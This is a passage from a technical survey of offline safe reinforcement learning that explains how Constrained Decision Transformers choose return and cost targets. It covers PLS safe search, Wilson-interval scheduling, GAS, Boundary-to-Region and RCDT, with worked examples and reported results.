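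PLS applies StageOpt to a finite set $\mathcal{Z}$ of candidate target pairs:

1. The operator supplies a starting pair whose average cost is already known to be within the budget $b$.
2. For each candidate $z$, the program computes the interval $\mu_c(z) \pm \alpha_j\, \sigma_c(z)$, where $j$ is the round and $\alpha_j$ is a confidence multiplier. It keeps only the part that overlaps with the previous round's interval. The ends of the result are a lower bound $\ell(z)$ and an upper bound $u(z)$ on the average cost.
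3. For each safe pair $z$, the program adds every neighbour $z'$ that satisfies
$$u(z) + L\, d(z, z') \le b ,$$
where $d$ is the distance between the two pairs and $L$ is the most that the average cost can change per unit of distance.
4. Among the safe pairs that might still enlarge the set, the program tests the one with the widest interval and updates both models.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the widest of those intervals is narrower than a chosen tolerance.
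6. The program then turns to return. In each round it tests the safe pair with the highest optimistic estimate, $\mu_r(z) + \alpha_j\,\sigma_r(z)$, and updates the models again.
7. The policy goes into regular use with the final pair.

Suppose the budget is 20, a tested pair has an upper bound of 14, and $L = 2$. The program can then add any candidate up to 3 units away, because the cost can rise by at most 6 over that distance, which keeps it within the budget.

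In step 4, a pair is worth testing if a good result would add at least one new neighbour to the set, which means that $\ell(z) + L\,d(z,z') \le b$ for some candidate outside it. Wachi and colleagues print a minus sign in front of $L$, but then every safe pair would qualify while any candidate remained outside. They probably meant the plus sign, which follows from StageOpt's version of the rule.

In step 6, the optimistic estimate favours pairs whose predicted return is high or very uncertain. This optimism is harmless because the program can choose only from pairs that have already passed the safety rule.

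Because the program only narrows the intervals, a pair that enters the safe set stays there. This makes sense if the environment stays the same throughout the search.

### The confidence multiplier

The safety of the trials depends on $u(z)$ being a true upper bound for every candidate in every round. PLS uses

$$\alpha_j = \sqrt{2\log\frac{|\mathcal{Z}|\, j^2 \pi^2}{6\Delta}},$$

where $|\mathcal{Z}|$ is the number of candidate pairs, $\Delta$ is the failure probability that the operator accepts, and $\pi$ is the number 3.14…, not a policy.

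The formula comes from adding up the chances of error. A Gaussian variable lands more than $\alpha$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at most $e^{-\alpha^2/2}$. Substituting $\alpha_j$ gives $6\Delta / (|\mathcal{Z}|\, j^2 \pi^2)$ for one candidate in one round. Summing over all the candidates gives $6\Delta/(j^2\pi^2)$. Since $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the total over any number of rounds is at most $\Delta$.

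With 100 candidate pairs, round 10 and a failure probability of 0.05,

$$\alpha_{10} = \sqrt{2\log\frac{100 \times 100 \times \pi^2}{0.3}} \approx 5.0 .$$

So the interval extends five standard deviations on each side of the estimate, compared with about two for an ordinary 95 per cent interval at a single point. If the standard deviation for a pair is 1 cost point and the budget is 20, the pair's estimated cost has to be about 15 or less for its upper bound to fit within the budget. The multiplier grows slowly with the number of rounds and candidates, reaching 5.9 in round 100, or in round 10 with 10,000 candidates.

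### A search on the wet track

The lap example shows how the rule behaves after a shift. Suppose the policy reads its targets only at the start of an episode. The candidates are the eleven target pairs $(60 + 4k,\, 2k)$ that correspond to $k$ fast laps on the dry track, and the distance between two pairs is their difference in $k$. On the wet track each fast lap adds 4 to the cost, so $L$ must be at least 4, whereas 2 would be enough on the dry track. The budget is 12.

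The search starts from (60, 0), which produces ten slow laps. Suppose the trials give this pair an upper bound of 2 on its cost. The pairs for one and two fast laps enter the safe set, because $2 + 4 \times 2 = 10$, but the pair for three does not, because $2 + 4 \times 3 = 14$. The program tests the pair for two fast laps, measures a cost of 8, and gives it an upper bound of 9. The bound for three fast laps is now $9 + 4 = 13$, which is still over budget.

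The search therefore ends with two fast laps, a return of 68 and a cost of 8. The best achievable result is a return of 72 at a cost of 12, but that cost equals the budget, so the search rejects that pair if any uncertainty remains. The program gives up 4 points of return, but it never tries (84, 12), the pair that looked right on the dry track and has a cost of 24 on the wet one.

The search also depends on where it starts. Sui and colleagues point out that, with the usual prior, no candidate can count as safe before any measurement, so the operator has to supply the first one. If unsafe pairs surround the safe region containing the starting pair, the search cannot reach a better region beyond them. *GoSafe* (2021) describes the same limit for SafeOpt, which can guarantee finding only the best setting connected to its initial safe set.

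### Why cost should change smoothly with the target

The method only works if nearby pairs produce similar results. A network could in principle behave quite differently after a tiny change in its targets, and then a test of one pair would reveal nothing about its neighbours. Wachi and colleagues therefore analyse the relation between requested and realised totals. Write $J(z) = (J_r(z), J_c(z))$, let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode and $n$ the number of logged episodes, and scale rewards and costs to lie between 0 and 1 per step. Their Theorem 1 states that

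$$\left\lVert J(z) - z - \frac{H^2}{\sqrt{n}}\, F(z) \right\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon(z) + o_P\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $F$ is a random function drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero, $\varepsilon(z)$ is a small bias, and the last term shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. In words, the gap between what the policy delivers and what the operator asked for is a random function of the target, scaled by $H^2/\sqrt{n}$, plus a small bias. The random function is smooth if the network's action probabilities, and their gradients with respect to its weights, change smoothly with the targets.

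The randomness in $F$ comes from training. Another log of the same size from the same environment would have produced slightly different weights and so a different pattern of errors. After training, the weights and $F$ are fixed, and the trial episodes measure $F$.

The bias has several causes, including randomness in the environment and a network that may be unable to represent the ideal conditioned policy. The theorem divides the effect of the randomness by the density of logged episodes at the requested pair. It requires that density to be above zero, so it does not cover pairs that no logged episode could have produced, which often include CDT's usual starting pair.

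The theorem does not show that the gap is small. Ant-Run, one of the test tasks, has 200 steps, so $H^2 = 40{,}000$, and $H^2/\sqrt{n}$ falls to 1 only with 1.6 billion logged episodes. With 2,000 episodes it is about 900, although returns on the theorem's scale cannot exceed 200. The values of $F$ may be tiny, in which case the gap would be much smaller than $H^2/\sqrt{n}$. It is better to treat the theorem as support for using a smooth Gaussian model and to judge the size of the gap from the trials.

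### The safety and near-optimality theorems

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - \Delta$, every pair that PLS tests has an average cost within the budget. It assumes that the starting pair is safe, that the cost model is correct, and that $L$ really does limit how fast the cost changes. The proof is short. The multiplier ensures that $J_c(z) \le u(z)$ for all candidates at once, with the stated probability. For any neighbour $z'$ that the rule admits,

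$$J_c(z') \le J_c(z) + L\,d(z,z') \le u(z) + L\,d(z,z') \le b .$$

The guarantee covers the average cost of each pair, so single episodes can still exceed the budget.

The near-optimality theorem guarantees that, after enough measurements in the second stage, at least one tested pair has an average return within a chosen margin of that of the best pair the search could safely reach, again with probability at least $1 - \Delta$. The margin is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of measurements, so halving it takes about four times as many. The guarantee applies to the best tested pair, but the published pseudocode keeps the last one tested for regular use. An operator could fix this mismatch by choosing the tested pair with the best measured return.

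Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that finding near-optimal targets does not guarantee a near-optimal policy, because there may be no target that produces the best behaviour.

### Results on nine tasks

Wachi and colleagues tested PLS on nine simulated robot tasks with a budget of 20. They compared it with six offline methods, including a CDT with the usual fixed targets. PLS used the same network settings as that CDT, so the two differed only in how they chose the targets. The table gives average returns, on a scale from 0 to 1, and average normalised costs over five runs.

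| Task | Return, fixed targets | Cost, fixed targets | Return, PLS | Cost, PLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Run | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.47 | 2.23 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Car-Circle | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Drone-Run | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.60 | 1.12 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Ant-Velocity | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Walker2d-Velocity | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
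| HalfCheetah-Velocity | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Hopper-Velocity | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.83 | 0.42 |

PLS stayed within the cost budget on all nine tasks, while each of the six other methods exceeded it on at least one. On Ant-Circle, fixed targets led to a cost of 2.23, more than twice the budget. PLS reduced the cost to 0.77, and the return fell from 0.47 to 0.41. On Drone-Circle, PLS reduced the cost from 1.12 to 0.90 with almost no loss of return.

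Where fixed targets left much of the cost budget unused, PLS sometimes used more of it to earn a higher return. The clearest case is Hopper-Velocity, where the return rose from 0.68 to 0.83 and the cost from 0.12 to 0.42. Across the nine tasks, the average return was 0.74 for PLS and 0.72 for fixed targets, so PLS did not get its safer results by being more cautious overall.

These costs are averages over runs, and a single run can be worse. On Ant-Velocity the average cost was 0.82 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so a run one standard deviation above the average would slightly exceed the budget.

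With a budget of 40, the same frozen policies again stayed within budget on all nine tasks after a new search. This supports the claim that one policy can serve several budgets. However, the search did not always make good use of the larger budget. On Ant-Run, the return fell from 0.78 to 0.70 when the budget doubled, even though every pair that is safe at 20 is also safe at 40. The standard deviation at the lower budget was 0.06, so part of the drop may be due to chance.

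The other methods had no trial episodes, so the comparison shows that trials help but not that Gaussian processes are needed. A plain grid search with the same number of episodes would have tested that. Simply lowering the cost target would not always have worked. On Ant-Circle, lowering it from 40 to 20 raised the fixed-target policy's average cost from about 32 to about 45.

### The trials themselves

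Each tested pair took 20 episodes, so a search that tests ten pairs uses 200. Wachi and colleagues drew the starting pairs from ranges they set by hand for each task. The cost targets ranged from 0 to 5, and the return targets on Ant-Circle, for instance, from 250 to 300. They argue that an operator can easily find a safe starting pair by choosing low targets, but this is true only if the policy's cost is low when its targets are low.

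Most of the pairs that PLS tested stayed within budget, but some exceeded it, after which the search quickly returned to safe ones. Wachi and colleagues say the violations occurred because the guarantee is probabilistic and an accurate Gaussian process is not always feasible. The program runs each unsafe pair for 20 episodes before updating the models.

The experiments also departed from the algorithm in the safety theorem by setting $L = 0$. Taken literally, the expansion rule would then admit every candidate as soon as one safe pair had an upper bound within the budget, so the program presumably judged each candidate by its own upper bound instead. Safety then depends more on the Gaussian process predicting untested pairs correctly, because there is no separate limit on how fast the cost can rise.

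The experiments show that a search can correct targets that were wrong from the start and adapt a frozen policy to a new budget. PLS could in principle correct for changed dynamics in the same way, since it measures outcomes in the deployment environment. However, Wachi and colleagues reported tests only in the standard benchmark environments, with the same dynamics in training and deployment.

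## The case for recalibrating targets: scheduling them from episode counts

*Safe-CDT*, apparently a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), addresses the case missing from the PLS experiments, where a CDT moves to an environment in which both the dynamics and the budget differ. It adjusts the targets according to how often the policy can achieve them, reweights by cost, and finetunes the policy with a small number of extra weights. Because of the finetuning, the method is not pure target recalibration.

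The abstract gives no formulas for these techniques. Each has a standard form, though the versions in Safe-CDT may differ.

### The Wilson interval

The targets depend on what the abstract calls "Wilson-score achievability estimates". The Wilson interval is a range of plausible values for a success rate, based on a count of successes. An operator could run the policy $n$ times with one pair of targets and count the episodes that stay within the budget. The abstract doesn't define achievability, so a success might also require the policy to reach its return target.

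If $k$ of the $n$ episodes succeed, the observed rate is $\hat p = k/n$. The usual textbook interval for the true rate is

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}},$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95 per cent confidence. It works badly for small samples. With eight successes in ten episodes, it runs from 55 to 105 per cent. If the operator counts violations instead and sees none in ten episodes, $\hat p = 0$ and the interval has no width at all, as if ten clean episodes proved that the policy never exceeds the budget.

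The statistician Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. It contains every rate $p$ that is consistent with the observed one, using the spread that $p$ itself would produce:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

Squaring both sides and solving for $p$ gives the limits

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} .$$

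For eight successes in ten episodes, the interval now runs from 49 to 94 per cent. Its midpoint is the success rate the operator would get by adding about four imaginary episodes, half of them successes. Adding these episodes changes the rate a great deal when $n$ is 10 and hardly at all when $n$ is 1,000.

When there are no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate simplifies to

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} .$$

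After ten episodes without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate is therefore 27.8 per cent, and after twenty it is 16.1 per cent. Lowering it to 5 per cent takes 73 such episodes.

### Scheduling targets from counts

To see how such a schedule could work, suppose that in the lap example the cost of a fast lap on the wet track now varies around an average of 4, the budget is still 12, and the policy reads its targets only at the start. The operator accepts a violation rate of up to 20 per cent and tries three target pairs for 20 episodes each.

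| Starting targets | Fast laps | Episodes over budget | Wilson interval for the violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (72, 6) | 3 | 5 of 20 | 11.2% to 46.9% |
| (68, 4) | 2 | 1 of 20 | 0.9% to 23.6% |
| (64, 2) | 1 | 0 of 20 | 0% to 16.1% |

The operator chooses (64, 2), the pair with the highest return among those whose upper limit is below 20 per cent. The pair (68, 4) exceeded the budget only once, but 20 episodes are too few to rule out a violation rate above 20 per cent. If another 20 episodes with (68, 4) all stay within budget, its upper limit falls to 12.9 per cent and the operator can switch to it.

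It can also move back if the track gets wetter, but old episodes delay this. A pair with 100 clean episodes on a damp track will keep a low upper limit for some time after heavy rain starts, unless the operator discards the older counts.

Counting needs fewer assumptions than the Gaussian processes in PLS, because the operator doesn't have to choose a kernel or a limit on how fast cost changes with the targets. Counts also measure the violation rate directly, while PLS bounds the average cost.

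However, counts ignore the size of a violation. With a budget of 12, they treat an episode with a cost of 13 the same as one with a cost of 60. They also give no information about pairs the operator hasn't tried. A Gaussian process can predict that a nearby pair is dangerous before anyone runs it, but with counts alone, the operator has to run the pair to find out.

### Reweighting by cost

Multiplicative reweighting usually means multiplying the weight $w_i$ of each option by a factor that shrinks as its cost $c_i$ rises,

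$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\, e^{-\eta c_i},$$

and then rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1. The number $\eta$ controls how strongly cost counts. The options could be actions, logged episodes or candidate targets, and the abstract doesn't specify which.

Suppose they are actions. With targets of (84, 12), the policy in the lap example starts with a fast lap 60 per cent of the time. If $\eta = 0.25$ and the program uses the wet-track cost of 4, the factor for a fast lap is 0.37 and the probability of starting with one drops to 36 per cent. If the program uses the log's cost of 2, the probability drops only to 48 per cent. Reweighting therefore corrects properly for the shift only if its costs come from the deployment environment.

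By contrast, reweighting logged episodes based only on their total return and cost would not change an ideal CDT. For a given history and pair of targets, the Bayes formula compares only logged episodes with the same totals. Those episodes all get the same weight, so the weights cancel. A real network has limited data and capacity, so it might still benefit from reweighting, because it would fit the low-cost episodes more closely.

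Neither version can add behaviour that is missing from the log, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

### Finetuning with LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, finetunes a network by training a small set of added weights. A layer of the network multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

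$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Usually $B$ starts at zero, so the finetuned policy starts out identical to the original.

The CDT that Wachi and colleagues used has a token size of $d = 128$, so a $d \times d$ matrix has 16,384 weights. With $r = 4$, LoRA trains 1,024 weights for that matrix, or about 6 per cent. Finetuning therefore takes little compute, and removing $BA$ restores the old policy. Behaviour may still change a lot, because a small change in weights can make the policy choose a different action.

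The benefit depends on the finetuning data, which the abstract doesn't describe. Episodes from the deployment environment would give the model examples with up-to-date totals. For example, wet-track episodes with three fast laps would include the pair (72, 12), which is missing from the original log, so running subtraction would again produce inputs the model had seen in training. Finetuning on the original log alone couldn't teach the model the new totals.

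Finetuning also gives up some of the appeal of recalibration. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the ideal as adjusting the balance between return and cost for each budget without retraining. A policy with new LoRA weights is no longer frozen, and its old episode counts may no longer apply. Wachi and colleagues found that the gap between target and realised totals varied between trained CDT models as well as between tasks. If the operator counts 20 clean episodes and then finetunes, the upper limit of 16.1 per cent applies to the previous policy, so it is safest to finetune first and count afterwards.

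### The theoretical claims

Liu and colleagues write that CDT lacks rigorous safety guarantees and that poorly chosen targets can still harm its performance. The Safe-CDT abstract claims three theoretical results relevant to these problems: finite-episode probabilistic safety bounds, a critical-budget threshold, and a sufficient condition for safety to transfer between environments. The abstract doesn't include the theorems or their assumptions.

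A finite-episode safety bound limits the true violation rate, with a stated confidence, after a fixed number of trials. The simplest case has no violations. A policy with violation rate $p$ produces $n$ clean episodes in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$, so with confidence $1-\delta$,

$$p \le 1 - \delta^{1/n} .$$

The limit for ten clean episodes and $\delta = 0.025$ is 30.8 per cent, slightly higher than Wilson's 27.8 per cent, because Wilson's formula relies on a normal approximation. A strict guarantee based on the Wilson interval would have to allow for that difference.

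The critical budget is the smallest budget a policy can meet. In the earlier version of the wet track where even slow laps cost 2, it is 20. For a policy with random costs, it might instead be the smallest budget that keeps the violation rate below an accepted level. Knowing the critical budget before deployment would help the operator recognize when to stop adjusting the targets and change the policy or the budget.

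A sufficient condition for safety transfer would guarantee that a policy that is safe in training stays safe at deployment, provided that the environments are similar enough. For example, suppose that each step costs at most 1 and that the next-state probabilities in the two environments differ by at most $\epsilon$. One can then pair up episodes from the two environments so that they separate with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step. Over $H$ steps, the average cost can rise by at most about $\epsilon H^2/2$. The policy therefore stays within budget on average if

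$$\text{average training cost} + \frac{\epsilon H^2}{2} \le b .$$

This condition is strict. With 200 steps, an average training cost of 10 and a budget of 20, $\epsilon$ can be at most 0.0005, or one step in 2,000. A policy that fails it may still be safe. On the wet track, for example, every fast lap has a different outcome from before, so the condition is useless, yet three fast laps still fit within the budget of 12.

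### Results on the main pair of environments

The main experiment moved a policy from CG1 to CG2, two environments in the DSRL benchmark. With a budget of 30, Safe-CDT had a mean cost of 8.56 and the lowest observed violation rate among the methods compared. Its safety on other pairs depended on the environment, so the main result may not hold elsewhere.

The labels probably stand for CarGoal1 and CarGoal2, the two levels of the Goal task for the Car robot. The second level has more obstacles, but the car responds to its controls in the same way. If so, the experiment mostly tests how a policy performs in new surroundings, and is weaker evidence about changes like the wet track, where the same manoeuvre has a different result.

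The mean cost is 29 per cent of the budget, which looks very safe, although that mean alone would allow up to 28 per cent of the episodes to exceed the budget. The low mean may also indicate that the policy is too cautious. For example, a car that never moves might incur no cost but never reach the goal. The abstract gives no returns, so it doesn't show how much reward the policy gave up for its low cost.

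The abstract doesn't give the violation rates or the number of episodes behind them either. The ranking could easily be due to chance if the samples were small. For instance, if one method exceeded the budget in none of 20 episodes and another in two, their Wilson intervals would be 0 to 16.1 per cent and 2.8 to 30.1 per cent, which overlap heavily.

The improvement also cannot be credited to any one of the three techniques, because the abstract reports no ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time). Better targets, reweighting or finetuning could each have lowered the cost. If the competing methods had no access to deployment episodes, the extra data might also explain part of the difference.

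Some indirect evidence suggests that scheduling the cost target was not enough. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) trained CDT on CarGoal1 and then lowered its cost target in stages to a fifth of the budget, running 100 episodes at each setting for each of three training runs. The average cost fell only from 40.9 to 37.8 and stayed over budget throughout. If CG1 is the same task as CarGoal1, lowering the cost target alone would be unlikely to bring the cost down to 8.56, though a lower return target might have helped. But Safe-CDT's abstract presents its 150-run target sweep as support for using the cost target to control the policy.

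A direct test would compare a policy with frozen weights and scheduled targets against a finetuned policy with fixed targets, with and without reweighting, and give each version the same number of deployment episodes. It would also need to report returns, because any version could lower its cost by doing less.

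## The case for building better targets into the model

Recalibration keeps the trained model unchanged and searches for targets that suit it. Another view is that the real weakness is having a person choose the targets at all. *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that CDT generates behaviour to fit the targets it receives but never checks whether they are feasible. An operator who doesn't know the best return achievable at a given cost can easily set the return target too high.

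This view leads to two kinds of fix. The model can predict a sensible target itself, or it can be trained to keep costs down even when the target is poor. Both happen before deployment, so neither needs the risky trial episodes that PLS uses.

### Asking for a quantile

LinkedIn uses predicted targets to decide which notifications to send. For each user, a ranking model picks the best available notification, and a policy then sends it as a push message, shows it as a badge on the app, or drops it. In *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*, Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a Decision Transformer to make this choice. The model has a separate return target for each of several rewards, including the predicted chance of a click, actual visits to the site and a penalty for sending too much.

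Two problems ruled out an ordinary return target. Subtracting each reward from the target requires knowing that reward before the next decision, but users often click later than that. And if the target is far outside the usual range, the actual return may differ greatly from it.

Their model instead predicts the distribution of future return from the user's recent history and current state. It does this through quantiles. The 0.7 quantile, for example, is the return that 70 per cent of similar logged cases fall at or below. To learn the quantile at level $\alpha$, training minimises the pinball loss between the prediction $\hat y$ and the return $y$ that followed:

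$$\rho_\alpha(\hat y, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y - \hat y) & \text{if } y \ge \hat y,\\ (1-\alpha)(\hat y - y) & \text{if } y < \hat y. \end{cases}$$

At $\alpha = 0.75$, a prediction that is 4 points too low adds 3 to the loss, and one that is 4 points too high adds 1. The loss is therefore smallest when three quarters of the returns lie below the prediction.

At run time, the operator chooses a quantile level such as 0.7. At every decision, the model predicts the return at that level and chooses an action conditioned on it, instead of subtracting each reward from a running target. The model interpolates between the levels it learned. If it learned the 0.5 and 0.75 quantiles, its estimate for 0.7 is 20 per cent of the 0.5 quantile plus 80 per cent of the 0.75 quantile.

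A quantile target stays within the range of returns that the model predicts after similar histories, so it avoids targets that almost no logged episode reached, but it does not remove the effect of luck. In the earlier gambling example, the log was split evenly between a safe action that returned 0.9 and a gamble that returned 1 a tenth of the time. The 0.7 quantile is 0.9, which leads to the safe action, while the 0.97 quantile is 1, which leads to the gamble and an average return of 0.1.

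Ocejo and colleagues collected one week of data from 2 per cent of LinkedIn's users, with some random decisions mixed in. On held-out users, the model predicted the logged action 96.7 per cent of the time, with a pinball loss of 0.358. The model therefore imitated the old policy well, but accuracy doesn't measure whether its targets were useful.

The live tests are more informative. Each ran for a week on 2 per cent of users. The first row below compares the complete system with LinkedIn's existing Conservative Q-Learning policy, and the other rows show what each component added.

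| Change | User sessions | Notifications sent | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | +0.72% | −1.68% | not significant |
| Basic Decision Transformer with fixed targets | +0.51% | −0.31% | −0.66% |
| Predicted targets | not significant | −1.18% | +0.43% |
| Longer history | +0.21% | −0.19% | not significant |

Predicted targets accounted for about 70 per cent of the reduction in notifications, but they had no significant effect on sessions. The gain in sessions came from the basic model and the longer history. The basic model used many more features than the old policy, so its gain did not come from return conditioning alone.

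The basic model's fixed targets were already the 70th percentile of returns for each group of users. The test therefore compares a group-level quantile with an individual one. A poorly chosen fixed target might have done much worse than either.

The operator also still has to choose the quantile. Ocejo and colleagues tuned it for each version of the model, and in a series of live tests the click-through rate rose as they raised the quantile for clicks. Tuning a quantile is close to recalibrating a target, but the quantile is easier to interpret.

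### Favouring expert returns

The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, a single model that plays many video games, uses a different rule. Scores vary so much between games that one target would not work for all of them, and the training data mix expert and non-expert play. The model predicts a distribution of returns and tilts it towards expert play with Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid x, \text{expert}) \propto P(R \mid x)\, P(\text{expert} \mid R, x).$$

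It then samples a target from the tilted distribution. The usual assumption is that the expert term grows exponentially with the return,

$$P(\text{expert} \mid R, x) \propto \exp\!\left(\omega\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right),$$

where $R_{\text{low}}$ and $R_{\text{high}}$ are the lowest and highest returns and $\omega$ sets the strength of the tilt. *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) sets out to improve this way of choosing targets. It notes that the rule treats a higher return as more expert-like in every case.

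When there is a budget, that assumption can produce a target that can't be met within it. In the lap example, the logged driver tossed a coin before each lap and averaged five fast laps. With $\omega = 10$, the tilt raises the average to 7.3 fast laps and gives a target return of about 89. Even on the dry track, 7.3 fast laps cost 14.6, which is above the budget of 12. A rule for constrained problems has to predict what is achievable within the cost limit.

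### Learning the best return within a cost limit

Goal-Assisted Stitching (GAS) makes this prediction with two goal functions. The first takes a state and a cost target and estimates the highest return-to-go among logged transitions that stay within the target. The second estimates the cost associated with that return. If the operator of the dry track asks for (84, 4), ideal goal functions would give (68, 4), because the best logged episode with a cost of 4 earned 68. The policy receives these goals as inputs along with the original targets.

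A literal maximum would be vulnerable to lucky episodes, so GAS uses expectile regression. For a sample $x$ and an estimate $v$, it minimises

$$\left|\alpha - \mathbb{1}(x < v)\right| (x - v)^2,$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the result is the ordinary mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches 1 it moves towards the maximum. Suppose an action returns 10 once in a hundred attempts and 0 otherwise. The estimate is 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.5$, about 0.8 at 0.9 and 5 at 0.99. A very high setting is therefore almost as easy to fool as the maximum itself.

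GAS also tries to combine good parts of different episodes, a technique called stitching. It calculates return and cost for segments of many lengths, not just from each step to the end of the episode. A good segment from the middle of one episode can then serve as an example for the last part of another.

Training also exposes the goal functions to unrealistic requests. GAS relabels individual transitions, whereas CDT copies and relabels whole episodes. GAS replaces the true return with a random value within a fraction $\delta$ of it, and the true cost with a random value between that cost and the maximum. The goal functions still learn from the true returns and costs, so they learn to turn an unrealistic request into a realistic one.

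Liu, Li and colleagues tested GAS on twelve tasks with budgets set as a share of each task's maximum cost. With tight budgets (10, 20 and 30 per cent), GAS's average cost was within the budget on all twelve, while CDT's exceeded it on eight. Some margins were small, as on the second level of the Circle task for the Point robot, where GAS's normalised cost was 0.99 with a standard deviation of about 0.2. GAS also had a lower return than CDT on some tasks. For the Car robot on the first level of Circle, the cost fell from 2.25 with CDT to 0.62 with GAS, and the return fell from 0.71 to 0.56.

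They then kept the budget at 20 per cent of the maximum cost and raised the return target. GAS stayed safe throughout, but without relabelling it was safe only for a narrow range of return targets. This is direct evidence that training can make a policy less sensitive to a badly chosen target. The value of $\alpha$ also mattered. GAS behaved much like CDT at 0.5, worked well from 0.6 to 0.9, and became unsafe on Drone-Run at 0.99. The result at 0.99 fits the concern about lucky outcomes.

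Other methods correct return targets with Q-values, which estimate the total future reward after taking an action. The Q-learning Decision Transformer, for example, replaces the returns in its training data with Q-values. This correction is harder in a constrained problem because the best return depends on the budget. Liu, Li and colleagues describe one extension to CDT that trains many separate policies to cover different constraints, and call it extremely inefficient.

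### Treating cost as a limit

Boundary-to-Region still lets the operator set the return target but changes what the cost target means. CDT learns both targets from the totals of logged episodes, so a cost target of 12 requests behaviour that costs 12, when the operator wants behaviour that costs at most 12. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* that CDT is wrong to treat the two targets alike, because return is a goal and cost is a limit. They add that few logged episodes have a cost close to the limit, so CDT has little data where errors are most dangerous.

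Their method first discards every episode whose cost exceeds the budget $b$. It then adds $b - C(\tau)$ to every cost token of each remaining episode so that the tokens start at $b$. CDT's relabelling uses the same kind of shift.

A logged episode with three fast laps has a cost of 6. If the budget is 12, the method adds the unused 6 to each of the episode's cost tokens. It adds the unused budget in the same way for every episode with zero to six fast laps, so they all start with a cost token of 12, but their return tokens range from 60 to 84.

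Since $C(\tau) - \hat C_t$ is the cost incurred before step $t$, the shifted token equals $b$ minus that cost, which is the remaining budget. It carries no information about how much of that budget the logged driver went on to use. The return target alone determines which of the safe behaviours the policy follows. At run time, subtracting each step's cost from the budget gives the same quantity, so the token keeps the meaning it had in training.

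The method kept its average cost within the budget on 35 of the 38 tasks in DSRL, and it had the highest return of the safe methods on 20. It exceeded the budget on the other three, Ant-Circle and both levels of Circle for the Car robot, with normalised costs from 1.36 to 2.14. Su and colleagues attribute these failures to the data, in which high returns come with high costs.

In the ablation tests, removing the shift raised costs on nearly all of the nine tasks and left returns unchanged. Removing the filter also raised costs and made results vary more between training runs. The method also uses rotary position embeddings, which tell the transformer how far apart two steps are. Replacing them with ordinary position embeddings both raised costs and lowered returns on some tasks.

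When costs are random, the filter can keep episodes that met the cost limit only by luck. In the earlier version of the lap example, a fast lap costs either 0 or 4 with equal probability. Ten fast laps cost 20 on average, but about 17 per cent of such episodes cost 12 or less, so the filter keeps them. Because these episodes have the highest return in the log, an operator who asks for the best "safe" return will get ten fast laps.

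The shift also ties the model to one budget. Su and colleagues focus on one budget at a time, though they report a proof of concept in which one model handles several.

### Penalising cost during training

RCDT, short for Return-Cost Regularized Constrained Decision Transformer, keeps the original cost target so that one policy can serve many budgets. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* motivates RCDT by extending the bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues from a return target to a pair of return and cost targets. The bound on the gap between targets and outcome has the same form, but $\alpha$ is now the smallest probability that a logged episode achieves both the return and the cost. A high return at a low cost is often rare, so the bound is weakest for the pairs that operators most want. As printed, the cost half of the theorem limits only how far the cost can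 fall below its target, but safety requires a limit on how far the cost can rise above the target. The same argument probably gives that limit too, because the cost of each step is bounded.

RCDT therefore adds other training signals to imitation. Its loss is

$$-\sum_{\tau} W_\tau \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid \cdot) \;-\; \eta\, \mathbb{E}[Q_r(s,a)] \;+\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[Q_c(s,a)],$$

where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are learned estimates of the future reward and cost after an action. The weight $W_\tau$ favours episodes with a high return and a cost below a reference level. The reward term steers the policy towards better actions, which keeps it from becoming too cautious, and the cost term penalises dangerous ones.

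The penalty $\lambda$ adjusts itself during training. After each batch, the program compares the estimated cost of the current policy, $\hat J_c$, with a reference budget $b_0$:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\!\big(0,\; \lambda + \xi\,(\hat J_c - b_0)\big),$$

with a small step size $\xi$. If the estimated cost is 15 and the reference is 10, the penalty grows, and if the cost falls to 8, the penalty shrinks. This adaptation ends with training, so the deployed policy does not respond to the costs it incurs by changing $\lambda$.

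$W_\tau$, like the episode weights discussed for Safe-CDT, would not change an ideal CDT, so only the reward and cost terms can change the ideal policy.

The table compares GAS, Boundary-to-Region and RCDT with the CDT results reported in each method's own paper. GAS scales returns differently from the other two, so its figures can be compared only with the CDT figures in the same row.

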